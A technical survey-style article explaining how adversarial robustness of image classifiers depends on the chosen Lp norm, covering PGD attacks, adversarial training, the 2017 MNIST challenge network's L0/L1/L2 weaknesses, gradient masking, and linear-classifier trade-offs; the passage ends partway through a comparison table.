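# Adversarial robustness and the choice of distance: why a classifier robust in one metric can be vulnerable in another

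## Perturbations, distances and budgets

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters its input to mislead it. Most research on it concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph or a program file, to one of a fixed list of classes ("cat" or "truck", "harmful" or "harmless"). The computer represents the input as a list of numbers. A neural network uses that list to compute a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

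A network can do very well on ordinary photographs and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. An attacker adds a small, carefully computed change, called a perturbation, that gives a wrong class the highest score. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe vision transformers, a newer architecture, as vulnerable in much the same way as earlier convolutional networks.

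Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input of $d$ values, $y$ its correct class and $\delta$ the perturbation. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an adversarial example at radius $\epsilon$ as a point $x+\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$ and $f(x+\delta) \ne y$. The norm $\|\delta\|$ measures the size of the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Zhao counts both the norm and the radius as part of the specification, so a claim that a classifier is robust is incomplete unless it states both.

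A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, wants and can do. A white-box attacker knows the network's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only query the network or practise on a substitute. Some attackers need one particular wrong class, while others accept any. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) represents what the attacker can do as a set $S$ of allowed perturbations for each input. This set can include nearly any kind of perturbation, such as small rotations, but in most work on images it is a ball containing every perturbation whose size, in some chosen norm, is at most $\epsilon$. The paper uses the L∞ ball to approximate the changes that leave an image looking the same to a person, and leaves better approximations to future work.

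### Four sizes for one change

Four measures of size recur in this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|,$$

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

L0 counts the values that change, regardless of how much each one changes. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size the same. Under an L0 budget, the attacker can change a few pixels to any colour. L1 is the total amount of change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread over many. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length. Because it squares each change, one large change counts for more than many small ones with the same total. L∞ is the largest single change, so under an L∞ budget the attacker can alter every value in the image slightly but cannot alter even one conspicuously.

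The differences are easiest to see on a real input size. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so $d = 3{,}072$. Researchers scale the values to run from 0 to 1, so one step of the usual 256-level colour scale is 1/255. For this dataset, Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, give the customary budgets as 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1. The table compares three simple changes with those budgets.

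| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One value moves by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Customary budget | – | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The faint overall change just fits the L∞ budget, but it is about three and a half times the L2 budget and eight times the L1 budget. Changing a single value by half its range fits the L2 and L1 budgets but is about 16 times the L∞ budget. Whitening one pixel fits only the L1 budget, which allows up to four such pixels. The whitened pixel and the faint change to the whole picture are almost the same size in L2, 1.73 and 1.74, although they look very different.

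So neither the L∞ ball nor the L1 ball contains the other at these budgets, and the same holds for either of them paired with the L2 ball. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p \geq 1$*, give the general condition. For two norms $L_p$ and $L_q$ with $p < q$, neither ball contains the other when

$$\epsilon_q < \epsilon_p < d^{\,1/p - 1/q}\,\epsilon_q .$$

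For L1 and L∞ the power of $d$ is $d$ itself, so the condition is $0.031 < 12 < 96.4$. Croce and Hein (2021) remark in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* that the L1 budget of 12 is far below the 96.4 at which the L1 ball would contain the L∞ ball. The condition matters because if one ball contained the other, robustness on the larger would guarantee robustness on the smaller.

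The balls overlap, since a small enough perturbation lies in all of them, but attackers have little reason to stay in the overlap. Croce and Hein (2019) attacked normally trained networks in L1 and in L∞, and none of the adversarial examples from either attack fell inside the other norm's ball.

### What the inequalities guarantee

Mathematics does link the sizes. For every perturbation of $d$ values,

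$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

Robustness at the usual budget in L2 or L∞ guarantees robustness in the other norm only within a radius well below its usual budget. Suppose a classifier withstands every perturbation of L2 size up to 0.5. It then also withstands every perturbation of L∞ size up to $0.5/\sqrt{d}$, because these have L2 size at most 0.5. For $d = 3{,}072$, that L∞ radius is about 0.009, a little over two colour levels, while the customary budget is eight. The guarantee is weaker still in the opposite direction. Robustness up to 8/255 in L∞ guarantees robustness in L2 only up to 8/255, about one-sixteenth of the usual 0.5.

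These inequalities cannot be tightened, because simple perturbations attain them exactly. A change to one value has the same size in L1, L2 and L∞, while an equal change to all values attains the factor $\sqrt{d}$. This factor grows with the size of the image, from 28 for a 784-pixel MNIST handwritten digit to about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. At high resolution, the converted guarantee is still true but nearly useless, so a proof of robustness in one norm converts poorly into another unless it uses more knowledge of the classifier.

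A classifier robust in one norm may also be robust in another, but the relationship between the norms alone guarantees very little robustness. Any further robustness depends on the particular classifier and has to be established by experiment or a separate proof.

### How an attacker searches a ball

A ball in 3,072 dimensions is too large to search exhaustively. Attackers use the network's own gradient as a guide. Training a network requires a loss $L$, a number that is high when the network's scores favour wrong classes. Its gradient $g$ with respect to the input gives, for each value in the image, the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard attack built on this. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss; the attacker is climbing.) In the L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues use, each step is

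$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big).$$

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point in the ball around it, then takes a step of length $\alpha$ to raise the loss. If the step leaves the allowed set, the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest point in the set. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single full-length step.

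The norm enters twice. It fixes the shape of the set in the projection, and it also fixes which direction counts as steepest, meaning the direction that gains the most loss per unit of budget. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, list the answers:

- In L∞ the steepest direction is $\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Every value moves by the same amount, up or down, because moving one value costs nothing extra once another has moved as far.
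- In L2 it is $g/\|g\|_2$, so each value moves in proportion to its influence on the loss.
- In L1 the whole step goes into the one value with the largest gradient.

How much an attacker can raise the loss depends on how the classifier's reliance is distributed over the input. To a first approximation, the best perturbation raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_q$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $p$ is the norm of the budget and $1/p + 1/q = 1$. If the gradient has the same magnitude $c$ on all 3,072 input values, the customary L∞ budget raises the loss by about $96c$, the L2 budget by $28c$ and the L1 budget by $12c$. If the gradient is instead $c$ on one value and zero elsewhere, the L∞ budget raises the loss by $0.031c$ and the L2 budget by $0.5c$, while the L1 budget is large enough to drive that value to black or white. A classifier that relies on many weak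 cues is therefore vulnerable mainly to L∞ perturbations, while one that relies on a few strong cues is more vulnerable to L1 perturbations.

L1 attacks took longer to get right than the others. Changing one value per step is very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh instead changed a chosen fraction of the most influential values together. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein then found a subtler fault. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the threat model is the part of the L1 ball that lies inside that box. Earlier attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box, which left part of the allowed set out of reach. When the box is taken into account, even the steepest first step spreads over many values, because each value can change by at most 1, far less than a budget of 12. Their corrected attack showed that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness. Comparisons between norms are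 therefore reliable only when the attack used for each norm is strong.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs a few steps of PGD on each, and updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Then comes the next batch, with new perturbations against the updated network. The method is expensive, since every attack step needs its own gradient computation. It is also still the usual defence; Zhang and colleagues treat it as such in 2026.

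The formula includes the set $S$, so somebody has to choose it before training starts. If the inner maximum is low for every image, no perturbation in $S$ does much harm. The objective does not include perturbations outside $S$, so it does not reward the network for resisting them.

Robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still classifies correctly under attack within the budget, is the usual measure of success. The reported number is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. One-step attacks reduced this to 56.1%, seven steps of PGD to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%, all with the same L∞ budget of 8/255.

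Mądry and colleagues had grounds for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence about gradient attacks in the L∞ ball, but not about other balls. Zhao warns that a failed attack does not prove robustness, because gradient masking (a network whose gradients give the attacker no useful signal) can also make an attack fail. Later evaluations often guard against this by using AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that includes one that needs no gradients.

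### Average accuracy and union accuracy

A classifier tested under several norms has a robust accuracy for each, and Tramèr and Boneh define two ways to combine them into a single number. Average accuracy is the mean of the accuracies under each perturbation type. Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the network withstands every type on it, which is equivalent to letting the attacker choose the most damaging type for each image. They find the average clearer for showing trade-offs and the union more natural for security. The case for the union in security seems hard to dispute, because an attacker who has found the norm where the network is weak has no reason to spend equal effort on the others.

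The gap between average and union accuracy can be large. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models*, Croce and Hein tested a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, after adversarial training in L∞ on CIFAR-10. At the customary budgets, it kept 48.1% accuracy in L∞, 59.8% in L2 and 7.7% in L1. Its average accuracy was therefore 38.5%, but its union accuracy, which counts only images classified correctly under all three threats, was 7.7%.

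Union accuracy can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, but it can be lower, because different images may fail under different norms. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes the two extremes for a pair of norms. If every image that fails in the norm with higher accuracy also fails in the other, the union accuracy equals the lower of the two accuracies. If every image fails in exactly one of the two norms, the union accuracy is zero. Two accuracies of 50% each can therefore give a union accuracy anywhere from 0% to 50%, although their average is always 50%. A second ResNet-18 from Croce and Hein, trained in L2, is between these extremes, with accuracies of 27.3% in L∞, 68.7% in L2, 25.3% in L1 and 20.9% in the union. About 4% of the test images were classified correctly under the L1 attack but misclassified under at least one of the other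 attacks.

The trainer can attack each image in every norm and train on all the results, which targets average robustness, or train only on the most damaging result, which targets robustness to the union. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses robustness to the union as the common measure for comparing all such methods. With three norms, either approach takes about three times as much computation as ordinary adversarial training, and both require the perturbation types to be chosen in advance.

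## The MNIST digit classifier trained against L∞ perturbations

The best-known robust classifier of 2017 recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images with values near 0 for the black background and near 1 for the white ink. Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on these images, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. During training they ran 40 steps of PGD on every image and let each pixel change by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual L∞ limit for colour photographs. The limit cannot be much higher, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square.

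With ordinary training, this architecture correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images and 6.4% of those altered by a single step of the fast gradient sign method. With adversarial training, the figures were 98.8% and 95.6%. The strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD from 20 random starting points, reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 89.3%.

The group then invited other researchers to find stronger attacks. The rules in *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) let attackers change each pixel by at most 0.3. At first the organisers kept the network's parameters secret, and the best attack reduced its accuracy to 92.76%. They released the parameters in October 2017 and soon opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. The first entries on it reduced accuracy to 89.62%, and the best, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. The challenge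 closed to submissions in May 2022. Nearly four years of attempts by specialists had therefore lowered accuracy by less than two further percentage points, which is unusually good evidence of robustness for an empirical defence.

### A few large changes

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the rule about 0.3. They used the elastic-net attack, which Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) had introduced in *EAD* to find perturbations of small L1 size. Given an original image $x_0$ and a wrong digit $t$ that the attacker wants as the answer, the attack solves

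$$\min_{x}\; c\,f(x,t) + \beta\|x-x_0\|_1 + \|x-x_0\|_2^2, \qquad x \in [0,1]^{784},$$

$$f(x,t) = \max\Big\{\max_{j\neq t} Z_j(x) - Z_t(x),\; -\kappa\Big\},$$

where $Z_j(x)$ is the network's score for digit $j$. The term $f$ falls as the score for $t$ overtakes the others, and stops falling once $t$ leads by $\kappa$, which the authors call the confidence. The constant $c$ sets how much fooling the network counts against keeping the change small. With $\beta = 0$ the L1 term disappears, leaving the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong and widely used L2 attack.

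The L1 term makes the perturbation sparse. A squared penalty is almost zero for a tiny change, so it does little to stop an L2 attack from changing a pixel slightly. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the change, however small. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets every pixel within $\beta$ of its original value to that value and moves every other pixel back by $\beta$, so only pixels with a strong effect on the scores stay changed.

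Sharma and Chen built their examples to fool three undefended networks of the same architecture at once, without computing any gradients on the defended network. They expected that an image that fools all three would often fool a fourth. They used 1,000 random test images, each with a randomly chosen wrong digit as the target, and then ran the defended network on the resulting examples. The table gives the share classified as the target digit and the average sizes of the successful perturbations.

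| Attack | Success | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, random start | 68.5% | 188.3 | 8.95 | 0.60 |
| PGD, no random start | 75.1% | 144.5 | 7.41 | 0.92 |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 50 | 92.9% | 117.5 | 8.04 | 0.99 |
| Elastic net, confidence 30 | 85.8% | 49.6 | 5.18 | 1.00 |
| Elastic net, confidence 50 | 98.5% | 93.5 | 7.71 | 1.00 |

The elastic-net attack at confidence 50 succeeded far more often than PGD while making half the total change. Its perturbations are smaller in L1 and L2 than some that the network was trained to withstand. For example, changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L1 size of 235 and an L2 size of 8.4. The attack's perturbations are larger only in L∞, where they reach the maximum possible size.

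When any wrong digit counted as a success, PGD fooled the classifier 99.9% of the time, but its L∞ budget was 0.8, large enough that replacing the image with a grey square would have worked as well. The elastic-net attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with perturbations about a fifth as large as PGD's in L1.

Sharma and Chen also claim that their examples have minimal visual distortion, but the evidence for this is weaker because it consists of sample pictures. The untargeted samples were generated at confidence 10, where the attack succeeded on 39.9% of images with an average L1 perturbation of 19. The 98.5% success rate came from perturbations nearly five times that size, equivalent to inverting 93 pixels. An attack that can query the defended network directly needs much smaller perturbations.

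### Accuracy under L0, L2 and L∞ attacks

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran a large collection of attacks on the released network and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Several of the attacks were decision-based, meaning that they use only the network's final answer. One of these, the new Pointwise Attack, scatters black and white pixels over the image until the answer changes. It then restores the altered pixels one at a time wherever the answer stays wrong, until it can restore no more.

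The table gives the accuracy under attacks within each budget. The number in brackets is the median size of the smallest perturbation that caused a misclassification, which does not depend on the budget.

| Classifier | L0, 12 pixels | L2, 1.5 | L∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 19% (9) | 8% (1.1) | 0% (0.08) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 0% (4) | 35% (1.4) | 88% (0.34) |
| Network with rounded pixels | 38% (11) | 3% (0.9) | 64% (0.34) |
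| Analysis by synthesis | 78% (22) | 80% (2.3) | 8% (0.23) |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 82% (36) | 39% (1.3) | 77% (0.44) |

Changing four pixels was enough to make the adversarially trained network misclassify a typical digit, compared with nine for the undefended network. Training against L∞ perturbations had therefore made the classifier less robust in L0. It had helped a little in L2, where the median perturbation needed to cause an error rose from 1.1 to 1.4. Schott and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the L2 perturbations as just as small as for undefended networks, but this increase is much smaller than the fourfold rise in L∞.

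Rounding pixels explains part of the L∞ success. The network in the third row had no adversarial training, but it rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying, with the cut at 0.5. This removes a change of 0.3 to a pure black or white pixel, and most MNIST pixels are close to one or the other. Rounding alone gave the same median L∞ distance, 0.34, as adversarial training. At 0.3 the adversarially trained network was well ahead, with 88% accuracy against 64%, but its lead depends on the perturbation budget. Half its answers are wrong by 0.34, and Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured their own model with rounded pixels.

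### Filters with a threshold

Adversarial training had in fact found something close to rounding by itself. When Mądry and colleagues inspected the first layer of their network, they found that it used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter normally combines a small patch of pixels. With one weight it can only rescale a single pixel, and the operation that follows replaces negative results with zero. Tramèr and Boneh give the three filters of the challenge network as approximately

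$$\max(0,\,0.6(x-0.3)), \quad \max(0,\,1.34(x-0.3)), \quad \max(0,\,0.86(x-0.7)),$$

where $x$ is the value of one pixel. Suppose an attacker raises a background pixel from 0 to 0.3. All three outputs were zero and remain zero. The attacker can do this to the entire background, and almost nothing reaches the second layer, since the other 29 filters have very small weights. Ink is less well protected. If the attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the outputs drop from 0.42, 0.94 and 0.26 to 0.24, 0.54 and 0. So within the L∞ budget an attacker can dim the ink but can hardly add any.

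Under an L1 or L2 budget, adding ink is easy. A background pixel that goes from 0 to 1 gives exactly the outputs of real ink. Its L2 size is 1, and four such pixels have an L2 size of

$$\sqrt{1^2+1^2+1^2+1^2} = 2,$$

which is the L2 budget that Tramèr and Boneh use for MNIST. The same budget also pays for eleven pixels raised to 0.6, well above the first threshold. Their L1 budget of 10 pays for ten full-strength pixels. By contrast, the faint change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels is more than four times over the L2 budget and achieves much less.

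Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) exploited the same filters in another way in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*. They added one constant to every pixel, which lightened the background, and went beyond the 0.3 limit. The adversarially trained network lost accuracy on images that people read easily, and did worse than undefended or well-regularised networks. The shift only had to be large enough to push the background over the threshold, so the attack needed no search or gradient.

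The thresholds explain only part of the network's L∞ robustness. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the same features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image. The later layers, which also differ from those of an ordinary network, must contribute too.

### Why gradient attacks missed the weakness

Mądry and colleagues tested their network in L2 with only one attack, PGD. The network kept good accuracy up to an L2 size of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. Schott and colleagues read a median adversarial distance of more than 5 from Mądry and colleagues' plot, but found 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method that starts from a misclassified image and works back towards the original image.

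Robustness throughout the L∞ ball of radius 0.3 guarantees L2 robustness only up to a distance of 0.3. Galloway and colleagues tried to explain the classifier's apparent L2 robustness by pointing out that the ball extends to an L2 distance of 8.4, but it extends that far only at its corners.

Tramèr and Boneh attributed the good result to gradient masking. When a pixel is below 0.3, the derivative of every threshold filter is zero, so the gradient carries almost no information about the effect of turning that pixel white. Most pixels in an MNIST image are background pixels of this kind. As the attacker raises one, the loss stays nearly flat until the pixel passes the threshold, then climbs suddenly. PGD relies on the local slope to distribute its perturbation budget, so it cannot identify which background pixels are worth changing.

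The same filters do not hinder PGD in L∞. Changes of at most 0.3 rarely carry a pixel across a threshold, so within that ball the loss is smooth, if rather flat, and the gradient is a good guide. The filters therefore explain why PGD struggles in other metrics but not in L∞. The network's unusually small gradients, which other researchers had blamed, do not explain this difference, because they should have hampered L∞ attacks as well.

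A decision-based attack does not use gradients. It tries a change, checks whether the classifier's answer is still wrong, and keeps the change only if it is. On 1,000 test images, with an L2 budget of 2, Tramèr and Boneh measured 78.1% accuracy under PGD and 14.0% under the Boundary Attack. With an L1 budget of 10, accuracy was 66.9% under their own gradient attack and 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack. In L∞, the gradient attack was stronger, with accuracy of 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under a decision-based attack. An evaluation with only one kind of attack would have overestimated robustness in at least one norm. Sharma and Chen had avoided this problem by taking their gradients from undefended networks, which do not have the L∞-trained classifier's filters.

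Masking made the L∞-trained network look slightly more robust to L2 perturbations than a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained directly on them. Under L2 PGD, the L∞-trained network had 78.1% accuracy and the L2-trained network had 74.7%. When the strongest of all the L2 attacks was used on each image, accuracy fell to 11.3% for the L∞-trained network but only to 71.8% for the L2-trained network.

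### Training on all three norms

One possible fix is to raise the L∞ budget until it covers a change from black to white. Sharma and Chen retrained the network with larger budgets. At 0.3, its accuracy was 91.1% under the attack used in its training. At 0.4, accuracy fell to 11.35% on both altered and unaltered images, the same score as giving one digit every time. At 0.5 and above, no network could succeed, because an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square.

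Tramèr and Boneh instead trained on perturbations from all three norms, with budgets of 0.3 in L∞, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. One version of the training counted every attack equally, and the other counted only the most damaging attack on each image. The table compares these networks with networks trained in one norm. Each figure is the accuracy under the strongest attack on each image.

| Trained on | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Union |
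|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, equal weight | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, most damaging | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Conversely, networks trained against L1 or L2 perturbations have almost no accuracy against L∞ perturbations, though they do fairly well in each other's norm. Training against all three types raises union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under every type of attack, from at most 6.8% to about 50%, but a single network that matched the specialist in each norm could reach as much as 71.8%.

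Some of the shortfall may come from a real conflict between the norms, but some comes from the training method. Tramèr and Boneh found that the networks trained on all three norms had again learned threshold filters, which protect against L∞ perturbations but prevent the gradient attacks used in training from finding the L1 and L2 weaknesses. The training loss then falls even though the weaknesses remain. For the network trained on the most damaging attack, L2 accuracy was 75.7% under PGD and 59.7% under the Boundary Attack. More training of the same kind is not an obvious remedy, because the attacks cannot find the examples the network needs to learn from. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, or extending methods that prove robustness to several norms, and expect either to require a lot of computation.

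Oddly, the networks trained only against L1 or only against L2 perturbations did not learn threshold filters. Those filters would have given a lower training loss, but training reached a higher-loss solution that withstood the stronger attacks much better. Why training avoided the filters is unclear.

Schott and colleagues had tried a different kind of classifier, which they call analysis by synthesis. For each digit they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images of that digit from a short list of numbers, or code. To classify an image $x$, the model searches, for each digit $c$, for the code $z$ whose generated image $G_c(z)$ fits best:

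$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|G_c(z)-x\|_2^2 - K(z)\Big] + C.$$

Here $K(z)$ penalizes codes that are unusual for the digit, $\sigma$ sets how closely the images must match, and $C$ is a constant. The classifier picks the digit with the highest score, apart from some rescaling. Each search compares 8,000 random codes, then refines the best one with 50 gradient steps.

The score depends on a squared L2 distance, so a small L2 perturbation can change it only slightly. Schott and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on the L2 perturbation needed to change the model's classification, which averaged 0.69 over the test set. The bound assumes that the search finds the best code for each digit, which they could check only approximately. Many of the perturbations that changed the model's classification also made sense to a human reader. For example, a 4 that the model classified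 as a 9 had usually begun to look like a 9.

Neither version of the model resists attacks in all three norms, however. In the earlier table, the plain version keeps 80% accuracy in L2 but 8% in L∞, and the version with rounded pixels keeps 77% in L∞ but 39% in L2. Their union accuracies can therefore be at most 8% and 39%. Computing gradients through the search is also difficult, which might have made the model look stronger than it is. Schott and colleagues acknowledge this risk and designed one attack specifically for their model to reduce it. The method is slow, and a preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

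### Which claim the attacks refute

Mądry and colleagues claimed robustness only to L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, so most of these results do not contradict them. An L0, L1 or L2 attack that changes any pixel by more than 0.3 falls outside the claim. Schott and colleagues say that the network "overfits" the L∞ metric, but Tramèr and Boneh find that criticism somewhat unfair because the network does what it was trained to do. The relevant evidence for the original claim is the challenge leaderboard, where accuracy under attack fell from 89.62% to 88.00%.

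The attacks do refute the broader reading that small changes of any kind leave the classifier's answer intact, since changing four pixels was usually enough to alter it. The original paper somewhat encouraged this reading. It called the MNIST networks very robust to a wide range of powerful attacks, and it reported "significant resistance" to L2 perturbations based on PGD alone, a finding that turned out to be wrong.

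Sharma and Chen object instead that the 0.3 limit is an unrealistic constraint on an attacker. They dispute the usefulness of the L∞ claim without challenging its truth. Whether they are right depends on what limits the attacker in a given application. Nothing about a handwritten digit prevents someone from adding a few bright dots, which can change individual pixels by more than 0.3.

These figures are several years old. Most of the attacks on the 2017 network date from 2017 to 2019, and the union accuracy of 52.4% is a 2019 result for one training method, not an upper limit. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019), a later comparison of training algorithms, reported 91.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks at a budget of 0.3 with plain stochastic gradient descent and 83.5% with the adaptive method Adagrad. Its attacks differ from those on the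 leaderboard, so 91.5% is not necessarily an improvement on 88.00%.

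## A task on which no classifier resists both L1 and L∞ perturbations

The MNIST experiments don't show whether better training could have produced a network that resists L1, L2 and L∞ attacks equally well. On some tasks it could not, because no such classifier exists. Linear classifiers show why these goals conflict, since a short formula gives their robustness in every norm.

### Linear classifiers and dual norms

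A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers according to the sign of the total. Call this total the score, $w \cdot x + b$. Its gradient is $w$ at every input, so the earlier rule for what a budget of $\epsilon$ can achieve, only approximate for a network, is exact here: the attacker can shift the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_q$. The corresponding distance appears in Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. The smallest $L_p$ change that brings an input to the decision boundary has size

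$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

The norm in the denominator is called the dual of the attacker's norm. L1 and L∞ are duals of each other, and L2 is its own dual.

Take two linear classifiers on inputs of 100 values. The first has a weight of 1 on one value and 0 on the rest. The second has a weight of 0.1 on every value. For an input to which both give a score of 1, the distances to the boundary are:

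| Weights | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread over 100 values | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The spread-out weights are ten times more robust to L1 perturbations but ten times less robust to L∞ perturbations. Testing only in L2 would show no difference.

For any one linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every input's distance to the boundary by the same constant, so the inputs closest in L1 are also the closest in L∞. The constant differs between classifiers, so which of two classifiers is more robust can depend on the norm. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) warns against generalising from the linear case because, with a curved boundary, the norm can also change which inputs are vulnerable.

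The formula also indicates how to train for a given attacker. Support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, add a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, showed that, under mild conditions, penalising one norm of the weights is equivalent to training against the worst perturbations of limited size in the dual norm. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, concluded that a defender should penalise the largest absolute weight against an L1 attacker, which pushes the weights towards equal magnitude, and the sum of the absolute weights against an L∞ attacker, which pushes most of them to zero.

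They measure how even the weights are by $E = \|w\|_1/(d\,\|w\|_\infty)$. Multiplying $E$ by $d$ gives the ratio of a classifier's L1 distance to its L∞ distance. This ratio is 1 for the concentrated weights above and 100 for the spread-out ones.

Demontis and colleagues tested the L1 half of this advice on a spam filter with 200 word features and on a detector of malicious PDF files with 114 keyword counts. As they let the attacker change more features, the classifier with the penalty on its largest weight lost performance most slowly in both cases. They considered only sparse attacks realistic for these tasks, so they did not test the L∞ half. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) supports that half with a theoretical result that, in linear models, optimising L∞ robustness leads to sparse weights, while dense weights can be nearly optimal for L2 robustness.

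### One strong feature and many weak ones

A non-linear classifier might escape this conflict, since it can treat large and small changes to the same value differently. To rule that out for a particular task, one needs an argument that covers every possible classifier. The task comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. It has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

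$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

The weak features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean slightly above or below zero, depending on the class.

Suppose that $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.02$ and $p = 0.9$. A single weak feature has the correct sign only 50.8% of the time. When $y=+1$, the sum of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so it is positive unless it falls more than two standard deviations below its mean. Its sign therefore gives the right class 97.7% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong feature.

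An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which is always 1 or −1. But the attacker can move each weak feature by 0.04 towards the other class, which shifts the mean of the sum by 400, from 200 to −200. The summing rule is then right only 2.3% of the time.

With an L1 budget of 2, the summing rule is instead the more robust of the two. The attacker can change the strong feature from 1 to −1, or from −1 to 1, so the rule that relies on it is always wrong. The same budget moves the sum by only 2, to a mean of 198, so the summing rule is still right 97.6% of the time.

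The table includes two more rules. One is the most accurate rule possible on unaltered inputs. It weights each feature by how informative it is about the class and outputs the sign of $2.2\,x_0 + 0.04\sum_i x_i$. The other rule ignores the input. "Either" means the union accuracy.

| Rule | Clean | L∞, 0.04 | L1, 2 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 90% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% | 2.3% |
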